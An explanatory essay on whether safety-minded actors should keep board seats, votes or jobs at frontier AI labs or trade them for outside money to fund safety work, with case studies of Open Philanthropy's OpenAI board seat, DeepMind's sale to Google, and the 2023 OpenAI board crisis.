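# Inside influence at a frontier AI lab versus outside money for safety work

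## A position inside a lab or money outside it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some people and organisations hold board seats, blocks of votes or senior jobs at these companies mainly to reduce the harm AI could do. Many of them could trade this influence for money, sometimes billions of dollars, and spend it on safety work that no lab controls.

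The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has both influence inside the lab and a large financial stake in it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation also held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. That month, in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?*, Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, asked whether philanthropy should "take their share of that money and go" or hold to the purpose of the charity.

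A safety-motivated actor is a person or organization that deals with a lab mainly to reduce the harm its AI could do. Inside influence is power over a lab's decisions that comes from a board seat, votes, the right to appoint directors, or a job there. Outside money is money that organizations independent of the lab spend on safety research, evaluation, advocacy or oversight. Conversion means giving up a position or shares in a lab to obtain outside money.

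### What each position can do

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the company's business or directs the people who do, and it normally acts by majority vote. It exerts its influence mainly through the chief executive. Anthropic explains in its account of its governance that the board selects and oversees the leadership team, who hire and manage everyone else. Directors decide who runs the company and whether to approve a merger, and they can take up any other question they consider important enough, including the release of a model. They don't usually choose which experiments to run or which engineer works on a safety test. The law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. That protection is sensible, but it means a part-time director learns about the company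 largely from the managers the board is supposed to oversee.

A board seat gives its holder one vote. On a board of seven, a director needs three colleagues' votes to pass anything if everyone attends. But the seat also gives the director information and the chance to object before a decision is made.

The right to appoint a majority of the board is far stronger, because a majority can dismiss the chief executive. Where one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause, so other shareholders cannot simply vote these directors out. But the power is indirect. Someone who holds it and dislikes a planned release has to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model may be out by then. Others may also be able to override the right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the company's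 directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A shareholder with voting control holds more than half of the votes that shareholders cast. That shareholder can decide mergers and other questions put to shareholders, and can usually elect the board, although a company can reserve some board seats for a particular class of shares. A narrower right sometimes gives more influence over daily decisions. For example, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

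Non-voting shares give their holder a claim on the company's value and little else. A large holder may still have leverage that doesn't come from the shares, as a supplier, a customer or a source of the next round of funding.

A senior safety employee has no legal right to overrule anybody, and the chief executive or the board can remove them. But they are present for choices that never reach a board meeting, such as which dangers to test for, how long to test and what to include in the report to the directors.

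### Whose interests directors must serve

How much a safety-minded director can do with a vote depends partly on the kind of organisation. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026), directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only insofar as doing so benefits the stockholders financially. A director who wanted to delay a profitable model would need to argue that the delay was in the stockholders' financial interest.

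A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that duty. Chan Loui thought an attorney general could remove directors who neglected the purpose, but she agreed with her interviewer that the threat to them personally had "no teeth", since they probably carry insurance. A nonprofit parent, such as the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company. The company's profits may come to matter more than the charity's purpose. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, urges public authorities to watch for this risk.

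OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public benefit named in their charters. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A safety group with $2 million of stock in a listed frontier lab could in principle sue, but it would probably lose, because a director meets the standard with any informed and disinterested decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it.

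The first ruling on these duties came in July 2026, in a case about a financing that would raise two investors' stake in a company from roughly 25% to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the court dismissed the claims against the directors. (Simmerman also helped design Anthropic's trust.) In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests even when they sell control. The legal form therefore gives directors considerable freedom to put safety ahead of profit but very little pressure to do so. Anthropic gave much the same reason for adding a trust, saying that the legal status permits directors to consider the public but does not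 make them accountable to it.

OpenAI's company has a stricter rule for safety and security decisions, in which its directors may consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.

### Formal and practical control

A legal right to decide does not guarantee that the decision will hold. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For a lab, formal control is the legal right to make or block a decision, and practical control is the ability to make it hold when staff, investors or partners resist.

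*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) illustrates the gap with an ice cream company. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of operations and finance. In July 2021 the board used its formal power to announce, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever then gave that company everything it needed to go on selling there permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

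Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in November 2023 at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back after most employees threatened to leave. They know of only three firms in which guardians of this kind can override investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission, and at Ben & Jerry's the arrangement held for about two decades before it broke. But the pressures they list are easy to recognise at any frontier lab, which needs investors' money, depends on larger technology companies as partners, and has founders and staff who own shares.

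Someone's practical control can also exceed their formal control. A respected researcher with no vote may get a launch delayed if the company fears they will resign and explain why.

### Selling the money and keeping the vote

An ordinary share gives its holder a say in the company's decisions (voting rights) and a claim on its value (economic rights). The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers, so a shareholder can have economic rights without voting rights.

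Take an invented company worth $10 billion, with 100 ordinary shares worth $100 million each. Its founder owns 20 of them, and also one special share that carries 51% of all votes and no claim on the company's value. The 100 ordinary shares divide the other 49% of the votes equally. Now the founder sells 16 ordinary shares and gives the proceeds to safety research:

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
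|---|---|---|
| Founder's ordinary shares | 20 | 4 |
| Founder's share of the company's value | 20% | 4% |
| Founder's share of the votes | 60.8% | about 53% |
| Money for safety research | $0 | $1.6 billion |

The founder has raised $1.6 billion and still wins every shareholder vote. An early investor who also sold 16 of 20 ordinary shares would raise the same sum and fall from 9.8% of the votes to about 2%, but those votes decided nothing because the founder held more than half. The choice is harder for a trust that owns only the special share, because it would have 51% of the votes and nothing to sell except that control.

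Anthropic's founders are in nearly the same position as the hypothetical founder. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and that a special share would preserve their say over the controlling vote even if they gave away 98%.

A position inside a lab can be converted into money outside it in several ways. A shareholder can sell shares and donate the cash, or give the shares to a charity that sells them later. An employee can leave and sell the stock earned on the job. The holder of a special right, such as the right to appoint directors, can give it up for cash or a larger economic stake. Chan Loui also raised the possibility of separating OpenAI's nonprofit from the company entirely, with the nonprofit taking the full value of its interest. It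 could then fund even a rival lab if it trusted that lab more.

Whether a holder can reverse the decision matters a good deal. An owner can sell some shares this year and reconsider next year, but a holder usually gives up the right to appoint a board majority all at once. OpenAI's foundation still has this choice, because its control rests on a special class of stock that the foundation's board may decide to relinquish. The foundation would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

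### What outside money can buy

Money outside a lab can pay for research that the lab has no commercial reason to do, at universities or nonprofits that are free to publish awkward results. It can also pay for people who do not answer to the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. These testers still need the lab's cooperation to examine a model before its release, which limits their independence.

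Outside money can also pay for advocacy. In an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose OpenAI's plan to take control away from its nonprofit. Money can also fund litigation, which is costly. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now competes with it, sued to stop the same plan.

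Public oversight is harder for donors to fund directly, since they cannot hire an attorney general, but they can fund the people who collect evidence, draft rules and brief officials. Occasionally the organisation being overseen pays. Under the California agreement, the attorney general may hire experts to review major changes at OpenAI, and the nonprofit must reimburse the reasonable cost.

### Who has faced the choice

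The actors started with different amounts of money and influence. Open Philanthropy, a funder of safety research, started with money and made a $30 million grant that brought a seat on OpenAI's board. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google and tried to keep some oversight of its technology through an ethics board. OpenAI's nonprofit started with control and very little cash; Chan Loui put its own funds at about $30 million in early 2025, when investors valued the company at $300 billion. Anthropic's founders hold both votes and shares. Its staff and early investors mostly hold shares with little voting power, so they lose less influence by selling, although an employee who leaves after selling also loses the influence of the job.

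People who favour keeping a position argue that directors and managers choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, while outsiders can only ask, publish or sue. Control of a leading lab is also scarce, and whoever buys it has little reason to sell it back, whereas a philanthropist can raise more money next year. Control may be worth keeping for a single emergency, even if it goes unused for years. Anthropic, for example, expects its trustees to leave everyday business alone and concern themselves with extreme events. Chan Loui argues that for a nonprofit like OpenAI's, grants to health or education do not replace the purpose of making sure that AI benefits humanity.

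People who favour outside money doubt that a position inside a lab carries as much power as it appears to. A board member who gradually gives way to investors and staff may end up lending their reputation to decisions others have made. Even a board that stood firm would restrain only one company, and Fried and Reiter expect competitors to rush into any profitable business that a more careful firm gives up. Bethany McLean, who interviewed Chan Loui, suggested that the disappearance of OpenAI would be "a blip" in the progress of AI. Outside money can support work on all the labs at once, and on the governments that might regulate them. Its recipients can criticise a lab without risking a job or a board seat there, and a donor who finds that a project isn't working can fund a different one.

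## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant for a seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy used a $30 million grant to get a seat on OpenAI's board. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away billions of dollars.

### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant, at $10 million a year for three years, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab about fifteen months old. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including research that made AI more capable. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director.

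OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this grant. It expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, "rather than simply from contributing funding". It thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but it made the grant mainly for the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. If that happened, a lab at the frontier would have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that only study the risks. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates. Donors can rarely gain influence at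 such a lab, because most belong to companies that don't need donations, but OpenAI was a nonprofit. Karnofsky also thought that the leading labs shape what AI researchers regard as a respectable career, so safety work at OpenAI could bring people into the field.

He planned to visit about once a week. He would press for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and for careful analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might create.

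Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Personal ties like these can help a director, because friends on the research staff may mention things that managers leave out of their reports to the board. They are also a reason to discount Open Philanthropy's judgement that OpenAI's leaders shared its values.

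### Karnofsky's term and what followed

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. The board briefly had four members after Elon Musk left in February 2018, and it had eight by the end of 2019. The grant's published terms did not limit the board's size, so Karnofsky's share of the votes could shrink whenever the board grew.

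About a year into the job, he was optimistic. He told Wiblin and Harris that OpenAI's leaders were genuinely committed to safety, although they had "plenty of disagreements" with Open Philanthropy about what that meant. He would not say what he had personally changed, because he thought a director shouldn't separate his own effect from the organisation's. When the grant came up for renewal, Open Philanthropy would ask whether OpenAI was doing everything it could for safety. If so, Open Philanthropy would be happy to continue, whether or not it deserved credit.

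That is a decent attitude for a colleague, but it is a poor test of the $30 million grant's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference the grant made compared with what would have happened without it. A lab with conscientious leaders would have passed Karnofsky's test even if he had not been on its board. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", which is closer to a test of that effect.

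Karnofsky discussed the grant again in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He said that much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that this had brought benefits, but he did not list them. According to a secondhand account, a colleague at Open Philanthropy thought the seat had led to good changes, but a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Someone on the funder's side made a more modest claim, that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them.

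One episode from Karnofsky's term has become public. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had first asked the board to push out the chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed. By Loeber's dates, Karnofsky was still a director at the time. He would have needed four other votes on the board of eight, and it isn't publicly known whether he supported the request or stood aside because Dario Amodei, who led the group, was by then his brother-in-law.

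Daniela Amodei, now Karnofsky's wife, was another of Anthropic's founders. In autumn 2021, Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board, citing the potential conflict of interest. OpenAI took his name off its website but issued no press release. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in September 2021. OpenAI introduced her as the director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her, since the seat appeared to be permanent. A reader objected beneath the essay that the deal had covered only three years and had long since expired. If so, Karnofsky could recommend Toner but not appoint her, and she could not pass the seat on to anyone. Commenters on the forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* also believed that Open Philanthropy had no formal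 seat after Karnofsky left, and that the arrangement had lasted only as long as the sitting directors allowed it.

Karnofsky's descriptions fit either reading. In 2018 he said he filled the seat but "the seat is held by the organization". In the later interview he spoke of a seat "for a few years". Both can be true if Open Philanthropy held the seat for the length of the grant. Neither suggests a durable right, such as the power to name and replace a director under a bylaw that the board can't change without the funder's consent.

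For comparison, Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes 2017 talks about a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk could have appointed four of twelve directors, a broader right than a seat for one named person. Altman and two other founders would have had one seat each.

Without such a right, Open Philanthropy's influence depended on who was on the board. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, advised a research centre that Open Philanthropy largely funded. They voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and lost their seats when he came back. The new board did not have to replace them with anyone the funder trusted.

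### How large the sum was

Donors had pledged the $1 billion that OpenAI expected to have eventually, but much of it had not arrived. Some people thought the seat was a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of that billion. Musk had given $38 million early on, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). In 2017, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $32 million in total that year.

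Safety groups worked with much smaller sums. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* records a grant of $3.75 million over three years to the institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does AI safety research.

| Compared with | Amount | Size of the OpenAI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges to OpenAI | about $1 billion | 3% |
| Musk's early donations | $38 million | about 80% |
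| OpenAI's spending in 2017 | about $32 million | nearly a third, counting one year's $10 million |
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | eight times as large |

At its 2017 rate of spending, OpenAI could have run for about eleven months on the whole grant.

The same money would have paid for eight grants like MIRI's, but Open Philanthropy probably couldn't have found eight groups to take them. In 2018, Karnofsky described the field as very small. One organisation that studied when AI might reach various abilities had only one or two people, and Open Philanthropy was still looking for someone who could judge the different lines of technical safety research. It was also giving away between $100 million and $200 million a year and expected to give far more. So the $10 million a year for OpenAI probably didn't take a grant away from another safety group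 in 2017. Open Philanthropy could have held the money, though, and bought more with it once there were more researchers to fund. Karnofsky's weekly visits also took time away from running the whole organisation.

### The dispute over its effect

Criticism began within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price was the warning sign. He reasoned that a lab with a billion dollars in pledges had little need for $30 million, so it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that someone deciding where to put resources a year later would see OpenAI among those grants and take its inclusion as an endorsement.

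Several readers disagreed in the comments. One, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations, doubted that OpenAI needed the endorsement, since it already had famous founders and was getting all the talent it wanted. Another pointed out that pledged money is not cash in hand, so $30 million might have mattered to OpenAI after all. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because the grant would then expand an organisation that he thought made AI more dangerous.

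His dilemma leaves out how OpenAI would have raised money without the grant. A grant can cover a large part of one year's budget and still make little difference over five years, if the lab would have raised the same sum elsewhere. Defenders use this argument to answer the charge that Open Philanthropy sped up a race. OpenAI already existed when the grant arrived. The person on the funder's side reviewed correspondence from the time and discussed it with Karnofsky. They concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round before 2019 and created its for-profit company sooner. Its first donors might also have given more. On this account, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI slightly.

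Critics answer that frontier research is risky, and that a lab with more money can try more experiments before it has to impress investors. If OpenAI had run short of money in 2018 after a string of disappointing results, it might never have persuaded Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. One defender of the grant estimated that people who went to work at OpenAI out of concern for AI's risks had brought powerful AI six months to three years closer. The defender also thought that their presence was probably good on balance, and that most of them would have joined even without the grant. But a small share of a large effect can still be important. If these recruits sped up progress by one year and the grant accounted for 2% of that, the grant would have brought powerful AI about a week closer.

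Whether a week's acceleration was worth it depends on what Karnofsky achieved. The same defender said that speeding up the race by 0.001% would be an excellent trade for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, but admitted that the real acceleration was probably much greater. A sceptic's instinct was that even a 0.1% speedup, which is also about a week over 20 years, would do more harm than the extra focus did good. None of these figures was measured, and the sceptic was willing to change their mind given a good counterargument.

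Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast by saying that OpenAI probably cared more about AI's risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But his argument is mainly about whether OpenAI was good for the world, and OpenAI would have existed with or without the grant.

### What evidence would settle it

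Board minutes and emails from 2017 to 2021 would show whether OpenAI changed a decision after Karnofsky objected to it. Finding out whether the money sped up research would require the lab's internal budgets, which might show experiments waiting for funds, and its letters to other possible donors. Outsiders could more easily investigate the question about endorsement by asking the safety-minded people who joined OpenAI in those years whether the grant influenced them.

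Most of the public evidence, such as tax filings that list the directors and Open Philanthropy's published reasons for the grant, can't show what Karnofsky changed. Some directors have since testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Toner said that the board found out about the launch from social media and that she was used to directors not being informed. Her testimony covers the period after Karnofsky left. He had visited the office every week or so and had friends among the researchers, so he may well have known more about the lab than later directors did.

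## DeepMind's sale to Google and the promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at intellectual tasks in general. In January 2014, they sold the lab to Google and tried to keep a say over its technology by writing conditions into the deal. This was three years before Open Philanthropy paid $30 million for a seat on another lab's board.

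### What the founders asked for

Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million. Hodson's 2019 magazine investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, puts it at $600 million. *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, led the deal personally and that Facebook had unsuccessfully courted DeepMind in 2012. Hodson writes that the founders didn't need to sell, because they had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. That gave them a good bargaining position, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating.

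The founders wanted DeepMind to operate as a separate entity inside Google, with a ban on military use and an ethics board. The evidence for the military ban is fairly good. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". Hassabis also did not dispute the point when an interviewer raised it in 2025.

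Much less is certain about the ethics board. News outlets reported in 2014 that Google was setting one up. Five years later, a person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the companies had signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that technology came to exist. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. Both sources were anonymous, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

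### The ethics board and the bid for independence

Hodson describes the board's powers and some of its members, but doesn't describe any meetings it held or decisions it made. The board may have had little to decide, because its authority covered AGI, a term Hassabis reserves for a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. In April 2025 he still thought AGI might be five to ten years away. Under that definition, the board had no obvious authority over the models Google was already selling.

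DeepMind's health division gave an early indication of how reliable a promise made inside Google was. Suleyman ran the division, which was building an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient got worse. He wrote in 2016 that nobody would ever link patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services, and he set up an independent panel to review the work. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division. Hodson, citing Freedom of Information requests, reports that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

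Panel member Mike Bracken had already resigned. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was mostly window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed when he asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's head, said its members had something more radical than Bracken expected, because they had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. That freedom did not give them the power to block the merger.

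The hospitals were in a stronger position because they had contracts with DeepMind, and the company said these would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed. Although Google could reorganise the division without asking anyone outside, it could not transfer the hospitals' contracts that way.

DeepMind's leaders also tried to get a firmer legal structure for the whole lab. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on their talks with Google. The options included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Either might have given DeepMind directors whom Google could not simply instruct. Google called off the talks in late April 2021, leaving DeepMind's work to be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, who could give honest advice but would be judging their own employer's plans.

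In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep up with competitors. The merger ended much of the separation that the founders had negotiated, but also put Hassabis in charge of a much larger organisation.

### The limit on military use

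For some years Google's own policy supported the military ban. In 2018 employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. That year Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

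Google removed the weapons and surveillance commitments in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked him about the 2014 contract and whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI, given that Google now sold DeepMind's technology to the American and Israeli militaries. Hassabis said no. He argued that the world had become more dangerous, that nobody could take the survival of democratic values for granted, and that freely available models let anyone use fairly good AI for anything. He said "nothing's changed about our principles", because the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

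This is a serious argument for working with governments, but it doesn't explain what happened to the contract. A ban is also quite different from a weighing test, because an outsider can check whether the company has sold its technology to an army, while a weighing test lets the company decide for itself whether the sale does more good than harm.

In April 2026 Google went further and amended its contract with the Pentagon to allow classified military work, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports. The military could use Google's Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. Google told Axios, in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Critics replied that the contract's wording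 on these points was not legally binding.

Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it first, and Turner never heard back from the senior staff. He learned from a group chat late at night that Google had signed the deal. Close to 600 employees had signed an open letter against it, according to Fortune (2026), but this time the company's leaders did not give way.

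Refusing had probably become riskier since 2018. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A Google executive who sympathised with the protesters would have had to argue for risking similar treatment while competitors took the business.

Ethics staff at Google won one dispute that year. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* reports this, citing Bloomberg. Internal review could still stop a project, but only at the company's discretion, and two months later Google gave the military broad access to its models.

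Turner resigned in June. In May a group of London staff had begun a campaign for a union, but Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service instead. The departures continued into the autumn. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, who had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and left over Google's American and Israeli military contracts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other staff who had left or were preparing to leave.

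### Why the promises were hard to enforce

Before the sale, Hassabis could refuse to sign. Afterwards Google was the only shareholder, and the strongest thing he could do was resign.

DeepMind also needed Google's money. It lost £282 million in 2017. That year it spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies in Google's group £54 million for its services. At that rate, the $600 million purchase price would have covered less than two years of losses. Training more capable models then required computing power that only a few companies had. An executive whose budget and computers come from the parent company can object to a contract, but can't easily take the lab elsewhere.

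Google could also weaken an agreement about DeepMind's independence by reorganising, without openly breaking it. It could move a division, merge two research groups or change who reported to whom. Each change had a reasonable business explanation. The health division, for example, would get more resources, and the merger with Brain would speed up research. After several such changes, it becomes difficult to say which technology counts as DeepMind's and falls under the 2014 terms.

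The review agreement may also have been hard to enforce in court. If DeepMind and Google were the only parties, Google owned the other party as soon as the sale closed, and a subsidiary rarely sues its parent. The founders might have had rights if they signed personally, but they would have been suing their employer. A source close to the company told Hodson that Google's parent had delayed by two years the date when they could leave with their full payment from the sale. A court might also have struggled to decide how much money a founder loses when an army uses a language model. No public official was responsible for enforcing the terms, whereas state attorneys general can enforce conditions on OpenAI's nonprofit.

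A stronger deal would have given someone outside Google the right to enforce it. The founders could have placed DeepMind's key code and patents in an independent trust, which would license them to Google for civilian use and could withdraw the licence after a breach. Google would probably have paid less for such a company, and might have decided not to buy it. The trust would also have lost leverage after a few years, because it would own the technology of 2014 while Google's staff developed replacements.

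The founders had some practical control. Hodson argued in 2019 that Hassabis held considerable power over Google as long as DeepMind's researchers were loyal to him, because Google didn't want to lose them to a competitor. This power depends on a believable threat to leave. Turner thinks Dean, whose departure would have hurt Google badly, could have stopped the Pentagon deal by threatening to quit, and guesses that Dean never made that threat. He infers this from the contract's lack of binding limits, which is weak evidence because Google might have refused Dean as well.

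Dean did leave in August 2026, though not in protest at the deal. He started a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop and told the New York Times that it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google will invest in the new company and supply its cloud computing. Dean will be more independent than he was as an employee, but he will still depend on Google for funding and computing, as DeepMind did.

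### What the founders got in return

Hassabis defends the sale by arguing that a position of trust proved more useful than a contract. Turner quotes him telling his biographer that he had at first wanted to guarantee safety in a "trustless" way, meaning without depending on anyone's good faith. He later decided to build real trust instead, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety issue came up.

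There are good arguments for the sale. DeepMind used Google's money and computers to build AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. After the 2023 merger, he ran the unit that built all of Google's most capable models. The head of that unit can influence what it trains, how long it tests a model and whom it hires, while the reported Ethics Board had power only over a technology that did not yet exist. If DeepMind had stayed independent and run out of money, Google would still have built frontier models, perhaps under someone who cared less about the risks.

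Turner responds by asking what the seat produced. He considers the Pentagon deal the clearest ethical line that the Gemini project will probably ever face, and it contained no binding concession. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Google sometimes held back, as it did in the drone contest, although no public evidence connects Hassabis to that decision. A single military contract is also a limited test of his influence over safety, which would mostly concern how models are trained and released.

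The position was also less secure than it looked. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, saying he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took over the daily running of the unit. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three anonymous engineers said that power was moving from London to California. One of them said that Google had been shifting reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputes their account and says that DeepMind keeps separate leadership and autonomy in research.

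Hassabis could have taken the money and left. Hodson estimates that his stock from the sale was worth around £100 million. That was probably more than the few safety groups of the time could have used. No grant could have put a safety-minded person in charge of Google's models, as Hassabis was for a little over three years.

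## The OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive in 2023

Unlike DeepMind's founders, who had no legal right to overrule Google, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

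### The board and its powers

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and worked there, Brockman as president and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who had followed Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky onto the board. These independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when announcing the dismissal.

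*Non-profit motives* reports that OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, and that the board answered only to itself. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of safe AGI that benefits humanity. They would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licences did not cover. The paper also notes that Microsoft had no vote, although it had pledged up to $13 billion.

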